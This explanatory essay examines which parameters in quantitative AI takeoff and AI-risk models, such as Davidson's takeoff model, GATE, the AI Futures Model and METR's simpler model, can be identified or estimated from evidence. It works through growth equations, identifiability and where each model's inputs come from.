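# Which parameters in quantitative models of AI takeoff and AI risk can be estimated from evidence

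## What the models calculate and when a number can be estimated

A model of AI takeoff is a set of equations that forecasts how fast AI will improve once AI systems do much of the work of improving it. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of valuable work to far exceeding people. Many of these models descend from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, which relates the pace of technical progress to the amount of research labour. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which makes applying Jones's model to AI less hypothetical. Related models estimate the chance that advanced AI ends in catastrophe. All of these models need parameters, which are numbers the modeller must supply, and a forecast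 can depend heavily on a single parameter.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ann and Ben, want to know what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. If better software alone kept progress accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Ann and Ben use the same growth equation and the same historical record, but they disagree about the weight of computing power in research, which is how much of the work of finding better algorithms is running experiments on chips rather than thinking. Ann gives computing power no weight, while Ben gives it two thirds because he believes AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on it. Ann therefore forecasts that each doubling of software quality will take about three quarters as long as the one before, and Ben forecasts that each will take nearly one and a half times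 as long.

Ben's figure comes from Ho and Whitfill (2025), who guess in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* that the share is between 0.59 and 0.75. They calculate that under Ben's assumption, all their estimates of the return on research fall to a third of their former size, below the level at which progress accelerates. The historical record may not show which forecaster is right. If companies expanded their staff and computing power at the same rate, Ann's weight and Ben's weight imply the same growth in past research effort and fit the record equally well.

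### The growth equation

The equation that Ann and Ben share is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality, E is research effort, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Modellers usually measure A by algorithmic efficiency, that is, by how little computing power a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the computing power, A has tripled.

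The exponent λ is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. If λ is 0.5, one per cent more effort makes progress half a per cent faster, and doubling the effort makes it only 41 per cent faster, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1 the term in A drops out, so a team of constant size adds the same absolute amount to A every year. By the time A has doubled, its percentage growth rate has halved.

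When AI research is fully automated, doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Substituting A for E gives a growth rate (dA/dt divided by A) proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress therefore speeds up as software improves if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

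The ratio r is also the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Doubling all the research ever done therefore quadruples software quality if r = 2, but raises it by only 41 per cent if r = 0.5. Historical data can inform estimates of r because software quality can grow at a steady rate only if β times that rate equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. Under steady growth, r is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring r this way. It is harder to estimate λ and β separately because the level of technology has no natural unit, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

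Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI. In Ann's forecast, which uses these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next two take 3.4 and 2.6 months, and progress reaches ten times its starting speed within about a year and a half. Ben gives a fixed stock of chips a weight of two thirds, so research effort grows only with the cube root of the number of AI researchers. This lowers the effective λ to 0.47 and leaves β unchanged. The growth rate then falls by almost a third with each doubling, so if the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, the next two take 6.6 and 9.6 months.

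Ben's cube root also assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is exactly 1. This parameter measures how easily one research input can replace another. Near 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. Above 1, research can continue with either input alone. Suppose that labour and computing power start out equal in amount and weight, and that labour then grows without limit while computing power stays fixed. Under the standard formula, research effort can rise at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 32-fold if σ is 0.83, and 512-fold if σ is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) uses 0.83 and gets a factor of about 30. This sensitivity is a problem because *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) could not determine from its data whether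 σ is above or below 1.

### When data can determine a number

A parameter is identifiable if enough data could tell any two of its values apart. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a guide to models in biology, gives the formal test. Each value of the parameter implies a probability distribution for the observations, and the parameter is identifiable if no two values imply the same distribution. A modeller can run this test with pencil and paper before collecting data.

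A shopkeeper who records only the day's takings can't work out how many customers came or how much each spent. Takings of £2,000 fit 100 customers who spend £20 each, but they also fit 200 customers who spend £10. Ten more years of takings would give a more precise average for the total without separating the two numbers, whereas even a short count of customers at the door would help separate them. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (Sosa and Betancourt, 2026) proves the general point that if two states of the world produce identically distributed data, no estimator can converge on the right answer in both, however much data or computing power the analyst has. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) makes the same point about surveys, where adding respondents doesn't solve the problem of people who refuse to answer. In such cases the analyst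 needs a different type of data or an assumption.

Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a company that doubles its chips and triples its algorithmic efficiency has six times as much. In many models, an AI system's performance depends only on effective compute. An outsider who sees performance improve but does not know how much computing power went into training cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better algorithms.

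A parameter is practically estimable if it is identifiable and if data that someone could realistically obtain would be enough to estimate it with useful precision. The elasticity of substitution, σ, meets the first condition but probably not the second. In the example above, doubling the research staff while holding computing power fixed should raise research effort by 39.7 per cent if σ is 0.83 and by 40.5 per cent if σ is 0.9. Perfect data would separate the two values, but it is hard to imagine a real experiment that measures research teams' output to within one per cent. The difference matters because the ceiling on research effort is 32-fold for the first value and 512-fold for the second. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) reports the same difficulty in a statistical model of decision-making. Adding choices between gambles with known odds made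 the decision maker's utilities identifiable in principle, but for the same number of choices, it narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than one per cent.

*Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (2018), a review, explains that more informative data can make an imprecise estimate more precise, but a parameter that fails the formal test cannot be estimated until someone measures a new kind of output or changes the model. How precise an estimate must be to be useful is less settled. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that no definition of practical identifiability is generally accepted, and *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) cites one that requires only a finite confidence interval. That requirement is too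 weak for takeoff models, because an interval for r from 0.4 to 2.5 is finite but includes both values that imply an explosion and values that imply a fizzle.

Data often confine a parameter to a range without fixing its value. Such a parameter is called partially identified. Suppose a test for a disease never misses a case, and ten per cent of a very large random sample test positive. If nobody knows how often the test gives a false alarm, the true share of sick people could be anything from zero to ten per cent. If laboratory work showed that at most five per cent of healthy people test positive, the range would shrink to between 5.3 and ten per cent. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, recommends first working out which values are consistent with the data alone, then reporting which of those values each added assumption rules out.

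The returns to research, r, can pose the same problem as the disease. Suppose, using figures invented for easy arithmetic, that in some period software quality doubled 1.2 times a year, research staff once a year and computing power 1.5 times a year. Then r is 1.2 if all the weight lies on staff and 0.8 if all of it lies on computing power. An analyst who doesn't know the weight can report only that r lies between these values, which are on either side of the threshold. Ben would narrow the range by equating the weight with computing power's share of spending, which is right if companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs that gets the research done. But stronger assumptions make an inference less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) advises researchers to accept a weaker conclusion than they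 had hoped for when the remaining range is wide.

Most modellers still want a single number and get it by calibration, which means choosing the value from separate sources or by judgement rather than fitting it to data within the model. (Biologists often use the word for the fitting itself, as Preston and colleagues do.) Calibration can be sound if the separate source measured the right thing, but the chosen value can also be a placeholder. Cunningham and colleagues lack the spending shares they need, so they assume for now that research effort triples every year. Davidson and Houlden (2025) say in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* that "guesswork and subjective judgement" significantly influence their results. The equation doesn't show how a value was chosen, so an auditor has to ask where it came from.

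### Five classes of evidence

The inputs of takeoff and risk models fall into five classes, according to what it would take to observe them.

1. Measured from public data. An example is growth in the computing power that developers use to train AI models, which Cunningham and colleagues put at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The class can lose members: figures for models released since 2024 are scarce.
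2. Measurable from data companies hold. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of research spending goes on running AI systems that do research. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting level, an outsider can infer only that the share began at one per cent or less.
3. Measurable by experiment. To learn how well labour replaces computing power, a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, concede that it is expensive, and offer cheaper substitutes, down to asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the chips.
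4. Observable only once takeoff is under way. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, where companies now employ thousands. Economists have checked the growth equation against growth of a few per cent a year. Whether λ keeps its value with a workforce a thousand times larger, no existing workforce can show.
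5. Not estimable by any feasible observation. The probability that the first AI systems far beyond human ability cause a catastrophe belongs here. History runs once. A safe outcome would favour a probability of 10 per cent over one of 40 per cent by odds of only three to two, and it would come after the risk had passed.

The boundaries between the classes depend on what counts as feasible. Cost is one limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether an algorithmic improvement still works at the largest scale requires enough computing power for a training run at that scale, which few organisations have. Access is another limit, and laws can change it. If governments required companies to report how they divide their research spending, as Chan and colleagues propose, that input could move from the second class to the first without any advance in method. Ethics rules out other observations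 regardless of cost, such as repeatedly releasing poorly controlled systems to count the resulting disasters, even though this would produce excellent data on the fifth class.

Requiring evidence to arrive before a decision rules out more measurements than it might seem to. Suppose AI systems take over a company's AI research tomorrow, and Ann and Ben watch the results. Both expect software quality to double in the first four and a half months, but Ann expects the second doubling around month eight and Ben around month eleven. They would see a clear difference only around month eight. If Ann is right, the software would by then be four times as good as at the start, and the next doubling would be less than three months away. The observation is inexpensive and accurate, and anyone with access to the company's records could make it, but it comes too late to count as feasible for a government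 that must decide beforehand whether to restrain automated research.

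## Listing a model's inputs and tracing each number to its source

An auditor can classify a model's inputs by evidence only after finding all of them, and some are set in the code, where users don't see them. GATE, a model of AI and the world economy from the research organisation Epoch AI, has an online version with dozens of adjustable settings. According to a footnote in *GATE* (2025), the paper on the model, Epoch fixed other inputs in the code because it saw very little doubt about their values. The rate at which AI chips wear out seems to be one of these, since the paper gives it as 0.3 a year but doesn't list it in the table of settings. The figure comes from measured failures among 18,688 graphics processors, now several generations old, in a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

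For each input, the auditor records the value, the range, the units and the original source of the number (a measurement, a survey, an analogy with another field or the modeller's own judgement). Finding the original source often means looking beyond the citation. For example, GATE's exponent on software research spending is 0.14, which means that doubling the spending speeds up progress by about 10 per cent. Epoch got 0.14 by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35. The 0.4 is an estimate for the chess program Stockfish, which Epoch used because the data for Stockfish were by far the best. The 0.35 converts money into research labour and has no citation in the paper. The auditor therefore records the source of 0.14 as an analogy with chess multiplied by a judgement.

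### Two models built on a training requirement

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, calculates the length of takeoff roughly as a distance divided by a speed. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020, and ends at 100 per cent. The distance is the "effective FLOP gap", which is the increase in effective compute required for training between the AI at the start and the AI at the end. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer.) Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10,000.

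The speed is the growth rate of effective compute in the largest training run. Effective compute is the product of spending, operations per dollar and software efficiency, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. At half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling, growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years. This calculation leaves out AI's contribution to its own development. In the full model, AI takes over more tasks in chip research, software research and the wider economy as training runs grow, which makes all three factors grow faster. With Davidson's best-guess inputs, takeoff then lasts about five years. He also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws the inputs at random from their ranges. The median result was 2.9 years, and 80 per cent of the results fell between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is below the best guess partly because some draws put full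 automation too close to existing systems to leave a gap of four orders of magnitude.

| Input to Davidson's model | Value | Where the number came from | Provisional evidence class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Analogy with biology, plus one order of magnitude by judgement | Observable only during takeoff |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 orders of magnitude (1 to 8) | Judgement, from several analogies | Observable only during takeoff |
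| Returns to hardware research | About 5 | Fit to data on graphics chips, 2006–2022 | Public data |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Progress in narrow fields and a "shaky estimate" of spending growth | Company data |
| Yearly growth in research spending after investors "wake up" to AI | 17% for hardware, 25% for software | Judgement; for hardware, partly from US defence and space research after 1945 | Public data |

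In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson ranks the training requirement first and the FLOP gap second among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. He took the requirement from Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) and added an order of magnitude because Cotra had forecast a somewhat easier milestone. For the gap, he chose four orders of magnitude as a compromise between a handful of rough comparisons. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be enough, which gives about five orders. A comparison based on brain size gave about two. People with brains 10 per cent larger score about five IQ points higher, and Davidson, "extrapolating heroically", estimated that a brain ten times as large would add 120 points.

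GATE includes a similar requirement in a model of the whole economy. Each year an imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. Larger training runs let AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and the planner invests some of the gain in more AI. The planner chooses the path that gives people the most valuable consumption over time, and the model outputs growth, investment and automation along that path for each year.

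| Input to GATE | Value | Where the number came from | Provisional evidence class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute to train AI that can do all tasks | 10^36.5 FLOP (10^33 to 10^41) | Cotra's analogies with biology | Observable only during takeoff |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance from today's largest run to the requirement | 0.55 (0.4 to 0.8) | Judgement, from studies of which jobs AI might affect | Observable only during takeoff |
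| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | About 0.6 | Middle of published estimates for whole economies | Public data, for today's economy |
| Exponent on software research spending | 0.14 | Analogy with chess, times a judgement | Company data |
| Highest possible software efficiency, relative to 2025 | 10^4 or 10^5 | Three rough arguments, one from the human brain | Observable only during takeoff, if then |

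GATE's FLOP gap is hard to compare with Davidson's because it is written as a share. Epoch put the largest training run at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude below the requirement. GATE's share of 0.55 is then about six orders, which makes its gap about a hundred times as wide as Davidson's.

### Two models built on current trends

The AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in December 2025, does not use a requirement from biology. The group first extrapolated time horizons to set the level of effective compute at which AI could do all coding. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The group then guessed the time horizon needed for an "Automated Coder", which is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its software engineers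 than stop using it.

From there the model runs in a loop. Effective compute determines what share of coding tasks AI can do. AI and human coders, together with the chips available for experiments, determine how many experiments the company can run. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A growth equation like the one Ann and Ben share uses that effort to calculate a new level of software efficiency, which gives a new level of effective compute.

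The model's authors have since changed how they set the coding milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, and some weight to revenue. Several of the inputs below vary by author, because each enters his own values.

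| Input to the AI Futures Model | Value | Where the number came from | Provisional evidence class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift in mid-2026 | 2× (Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate) | Judgement, after staff surveys and a trial | Experiment |
| Time for uplift minus 1 to double | 5 months (Kokotajlo) | Surveys of Anthropic staff, lengthened in deference to colleagues | Experiment |
| Rate at which AI's research taste improves with effective compute | 2.3, 2.69 or 3, depending on the forecaster | AI's past progress on other skills; for two forecasters, an unpublished test | Experiment up to human level, then only during takeoff |
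| Value of a top researcher's taste relative to a median researcher's | 4 or 4.35 | Judgement, partly informed by the same test | Experiment |
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and chips | About 0.87 | Judgement about research with far more labour or fewer chips | Experiment |
| Ceiling of the coding automation curve | 105% | Modellers' choice | Observable only during takeoff |

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a much smaller relative of this model in February 2026. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, the researcher Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and eight in his own. Kwa's model has two equations:

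dS/dt = (L/(1−f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each task has twice as many people at f = 0.5 and a hundred times as many at f = 0.99. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and computing power speed up research. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.21, so a hundredfold increase in labour per task makes research only about 2.6 times as fast.

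The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into automation. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how steeply automation rises from there. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50 to 99 per cent automation requires multiplying effective compute by about a thousand if 1/v is 1.5, and by about 240 million if it is 4.2.

| Input to METR's model | Value | Where the number came from | Provisional evidence class |
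|---|---|---|---|
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 | Educated guess | Experiment, repeated over time |
| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 | Educated guess | Company data |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Educated guess | Experiment |
| Software progress in January 2026 | 5× a year | Educated guess | Public data |
| Labour's share of the exponents, α/(α+ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 | Educated guess | Company data |
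| Growth in computing power | 2.6× a year until 2029, then slower | Epoch's estimates, then the AI Futures Model | Public data for the past; later years observable only as they come |

Kwa himself uses the term "educated guess." He took the values from other forecasting models and from asking around. The count of eight also depends on treating a whole time series as one input, although the paths for researchers and computing power together contain nine numbers, including the years when growth changes.

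### What METR left out, and whether it matters

Kwa dropped time horizons, along with the question of whether they will grow faster than exponentially. He also dropped research taste, which takes about six more inputs in the AI Futures Model, and assumed that AI is never the bottleneck on a task it can do. He replaced two estimated elasticities of substitution with fixed values. He set the elasticity between coding tasks to 0, compared with about 0.33 in the AI Futures Model, and raised the one between labour and computing power from 0.87 to 1. The second change is the only one he says brings automation forward. In his model, AI's share of research tasks approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it.

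Kwa's median forecast is still over 99 per cent automation of AI research in late 2032 (mid-2032 further down the same post). The most comparable milestone in the AI Futures Model is an AI that can do all AI research, which that model put in 2030 with Kokotajlo's inputs of December 2025. Kwa concludes that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, which is true in the sense that removing most of its components moved the date by only a couple of years. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes his model as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and some of his inputs come from that model, so errors in the shared inputs would make both dates wrong.

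The best argument for a detailed model is that a simpler one still depends on assumptions its modeller doesn't list. A reader of the AI Futures Model who thinks that AI's research taste will improve slowly can lower that parameter and see how the results change. Kwa's model has no such parameter, because he treats early research taste as part of the same skill as coding and ignores later research taste. He says this restricts the model to predicting the date of automation. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, takeoff after that date could be faster than his equations allow.

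But every extra input needs a value, and without evidence that value is a guess. A single guess can also badly distort a large model's results. Kwa says that one input, whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could alone move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He prefers to leave time horizons out because he thinks they are too poorly defined to determine that input's value.

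The 2026 update to the AI Futures Model includes a version with three inputs and reports that its results are similar to the full model's. If AI now doubles the speed of coding, the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times, then the gain has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Anthropic's staff put the present speed-up at 4 times in April 2026, and starting from there would shorten the wait to 13 months. Starting from Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 times would lengthen it to almost four years. Anyone can do this calculation and see which number to argue about, which is hard with a model that has 33 inputs.

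The small models are therefore the better choice for estimating the date of near-full automation. Most of what the large model adds is judgement, and the added judgements change the answer less than uncertainty about the inputs that all these models need. The speed of takeoff after that date depends on things Kwa left out, so a detailed model is hard to avoid there. It is also useful as a checklist of what a small model implicitly holds fixed.

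### How a listing goes wrong

Some assumptions are built into the form of an equation and have no number attached. The AI Futures Project's previous model, from April 2025, had no input for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its equations implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would permanently grow twice as fast. This is equivalent to setting β to 0 in the growth equation from the previous section. The AI Futures Project later wrote that it had not realised it was assuming this. Correcting the assumption, together with lowering estimates of how much early AI speeds up research, made its forecast about two years later.

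The ceiling on automation is a less obvious input. Kwa's curve levels off at 100 per cent and the AI Futures Model's at 105, a number Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. The two curves are hard to tell apart while AI does less than half of the work, but when the AI Futures Model's curve reaches full automation, Kwa's is at 95 per cent. People still do the other twentieth of the tasks, and in his model those tasks hold back the rest. Kwa says he ruled out full automation to be conservative, but the assumption isn't in his list of parameter values, so an auditor who copied only that list would miss it.

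A model's code can also differ from its description. Until the 2026 update, the code of the AI Futures Model treated today's rate of progress as the rate people would achieve without AI. This simplification did little harm while AI gave little help, but it made the forecasts too early as AI began to speed up research. GATE's paper gives the highest possible software efficiency as 10^4 in a table and 10^5 in the text. For the exponent on software research spending, the table lists a default of 0.0625, which is outside the listed range of 0.14 to 1. The matching table for hardware has 0.0625 and 0.14 the other way round, so somebody probably swapped them. An auditor has to read the code to find out which values the simulation uses.

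Copying an estimate can make it look better supported than it is, because each copy adds a citation. Davidson's training requirement of 10^36 FLOP and GATE's of 10^36.5 both come from Cotra, so their similarity is not independent confirmation. The two figures also have different units. Cotra estimated how many operations would be enough with 2020 algorithms, whereas GATE counts operations with early-2025 software, and its appendix shows no conversion. The same appendix cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which should have lowered the requirement a hundredfold over five years.

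GATE's figure for returns to hardware research has a similar history. Epoch started from Davidson's estimate that one doubling of cumulative spending produces about 5.2 doublings of computing power per dollar. It then applied the 0.35 that converts money into labour to only one of the two exponents, so their ratio in GATE's equation is about 1.8 instead of 5.2. That adjustment would be correct for an estimate of returns to labour, but Davidson estimated returns to spending. A reader who sees his name beside the input would wrongly assume that GATE uses his number.

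The list should end with any adjustments the forecaster made after running the model. These may well improve the forecast, but they are still inputs, and their source is judgement. Davidson adjusted his simulation results by eye to allow for things the model leaves out. One forecaster using the AI Futures Model got a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, thought this too confident and published 60 per cent. Kokotajlo expects the Automated Coder sooner than his co-author Eli Lifland does, and a post from the AI Futures Project attributes much of their disagreement outside the model to "a pure vibes-level difference".

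## Checking which inputs the equations allow data to determine

Once the list of inputs is complete, an auditor can check whether each one is identifiable. This check needs only the model's equations, so it is worth doing before collecting any data.

### What a steady history reveals

The formula for r under steady growth comes straight from Ann and Ben's growth equation. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

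g_A = E^λ / A^β

A fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate. When research effort grows at a steady rate g_E, the top grows at λ × g_E, while the bottom grows at β × g_A. Software quality can therefore grow steadily only if λ × g_E = β × g_A, which rearranges to

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

A modeller can calculate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β. But a history of steady growth, however long, cannot determine λ and β separately. If λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 fit the record, λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 fit it equally well once the modeller rescales the equation by a constant, because both pairs then imply the same software quality in every past year.

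Calculating g_E takes some care because research effort combines things with different units. Cunningham and colleagues count human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research. They average the three growth rates, weighting each by the input's share S of research spending:

g_E = S_staff × g_staff + S_experiments × g_experiments + S_AI × g_AI

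Strictly, the weights should be elasticities. A company's spending shares equal these elasticities if it buys the cheapest mix of inputs, because the last dollar it spends on chips then adds as much research as the last dollar on staff. If the company misjudges the mix, the shares still show what it believed each input was worth.

A missing spending share can greatly change the estimated growth in research effort. OpenAI disclosed hundredfold growth in internal coding over six months, or about 13 doublings a year. If AI researchers account for one per cent of research spending, that growth adds 0.13 doublings a year to research effort, but if they account for ten per cent, it adds 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest subtracting research price inflation from the growth of the whole research budget, but this requires the same shares because the price index has to weight chip prices,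 which fall quickly, against wages, which don't.

Both growth rates also have to come from the same steady period. If research effort starts growing twice as fast, g_A / g_E halves at once and recovers only as software progress catches up, so an estimate of r made before then would be too low. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect growth to stay steady if AI starts to accelerate its own development. Tadepalli's estimate has a milder version of the problem because it divides efficiency growth between April 2024 and November 2025 by staff growth largely since late 2022.

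### Whether progress accelerates, and how fast

Setting λ and β to 1.40 and 1.01 gives the same past growth as setting them to 0.70 and 0.505, but different future growth. Once AI does all the research, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(λ−β), so a one per cent rise in A raises the growth rate by λ − β per cent. The doubling time therefore falls by (λ − β) × ln 2 months every month.

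With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, that amount is 0.27 months. Suppose software quality doubles every 4.5 months at the start. Progress is ten times as fast when the doubling time has fallen to 0.45 months, and a fall of 4.05 months takes 15 months. In general,

time until growth is tenfold = 0.9 / ((λ − β) × g0)

where g0 is the initial growth rate, here 0.154 a month. Halving λ and β leaves r at 1.39 and the steady history unchanged, but the doubling time now falls half as fast, and the tenfold speed-up takes 30 months.

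Chan and colleagues get 17 months for the higher values because they add up successive doublings and count the first as taking the full 4.5 months. In the continuous calculation, progress speeds up during the first doubling, so that doubling takes only 3.9 months.

Data can therefore show whether progress would accelerate without showing how fast. Tadepalli derives a formula in which, after an allowance for duplicated work, each one per cent added to cumulative research raises the growth rate by r − 1 per cent, whatever the separate values of λ and β. A history of steady growth does not determine how many months that research would take.

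The example probably understates the problem, because it gives both pairs the same starting speed. In the growth equation, a workforce that suddenly became a thousand times larger would multiply the speed of progress by 1,000^λ, which is about 16,000 if λ is 1.40 and about 126 if it is 0.70. Neither figure is a believable forecast, but the difference between them shows that λ affects how fast an explosion would start as well as how fast it would build.

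### Separating efficiency from capability

The growth equation treats enough weak researchers as equal to one strong researcher. As Tadepalli points out, this means that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits software progress into efficiency, which is the research output per unit of computing power on tasks AI can do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do. A one per cent rise in the level of technology, A, raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent.

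With a fixed number of people and chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both of these ratios exceed 1:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη / β

capability returns: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another. If efficiency improves fast enough but capability doesn't, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed stock of chips has to cover all of it. (The chips in this model only run AI researchers. It leaves out the computing power for experiments that worries Ben.)

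The level of technology, A, has no natural scale, since it is a hidden quantity behind both efficiency and capability. One modeller could use A and another its square. A one per cent rise in A is a two per cent rise in its square, so the second modeller would get values of η, μ and β half as large from the same facts. No measurement could favour either choice, because both describe the same facts, but the ratios η/β and μ/β are the same for both modellers. Steady growth determines λ only jointly with β, so the data determine λη/β and λμ/β but none of the four elasticities alone.

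Changing the unit of technology is harmless because both modellers would still make the same forecasts. But in the 15-month example, where A was software quality measured on a fixed scale, halving λ and β changed the forecast by more than a year. An auditor who finds that data can't separate two parameters should check whether any of the model's forecasts depend on separating them.

Under steady growth, r_E equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. r_C equals the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by the product of 1 − σ and the growth rate of research effort. These rates contain no information about σ, and raising σ from 0 to 0.83, the range Tadepalli considers, multiplies r_C by almost six. The central value, 0.61, comes from GATE.

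Nobody outside the companies can observe the human-only share directly either. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task and rated how far AI has taken over each, but has published only totals. Tadepalli uses the time horizon as a substitute, assuming that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer, and that beyond some length, each doubling of task length reduces the share of work in longer tasks by the same fraction. The central estimate, based on 96 tasks from METR's test suite, is that each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that people still do, with a range of 30 to 73 per cent. Data can therefore determine r_C only in combination with these assumptions and a value of σ from elsewhere.

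### Four reasons an input can be out of reach

Sometimes the observations depend only on a combination of inputs, as with λ and β. Another example is METR's small model, where one input sets the effective compute at which AI can do half of all research tasks and another sets how gradually automation proceeds. Suppose a survey finds that AI now does a third of the tasks. At the steep end of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow 2.8-fold before AI does half of them, and at the gradual end it has to grow 18-fold. A single survey can't distinguish these cases, but a second could after effective compute had grown tenfold, because AI would then be doing 70 per cent of the tasks in the steep case and 46 per cent in the gradual one.

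Data can also fail to separate the effects of inputs that grew together. Chan and colleagues warn that existing estimates of r come from years when computing power grew rapidly. Some software improvements help mainly in large training runs, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An estimate that attributes these gains to software alone will be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. One unusual year could help separate the effects, for example if a company's chip deliveries failed while it kept hiring.

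Other inputs have no noticeable effect within the range observed so far. GATE's ceiling on software efficiency is either 10,000 or 100,000 times the 2025 level. If progress slows in proportion to the fraction of the ceiling that software has reached, the lower ceiling slows progress at the 2025 level by 0.01 per cent and the higher one by 0.001 per cent. No record of software progress is nearly precise enough to show the difference. Chan and colleagues say that physical and computational limits must eventually push r below 1, but that how much progress is possible before then is uncertain.

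The last difficulty is that some events happen at most once. Such an event can still reveal something about a threshold. When AI first becomes able to do all cognitive tasks, the effective compute used to train it will at least put an upper limit on Davidson's training requirement. But a single outcome is compatible with almost any probability, so the probability of a catastrophe would remain unknown whether or not one happened.

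### Finding the problem in a particular model

A computer can find many of these combinations automatically. *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a procedure for AI systems that design their own experiments. The procedure changes each parameter slightly and records the effect on every predicted observation in a table called a sensitivity matrix. If the effects of some combination of changes cancel out in every prediction, the data can't determine the parameters in that combination separately. Under steady growth, for example, raising both λ and β by one per cent changes no prediction. The calculation covers only small changes around chosen parameter values, so an auditor should repeat it for several sets of values.

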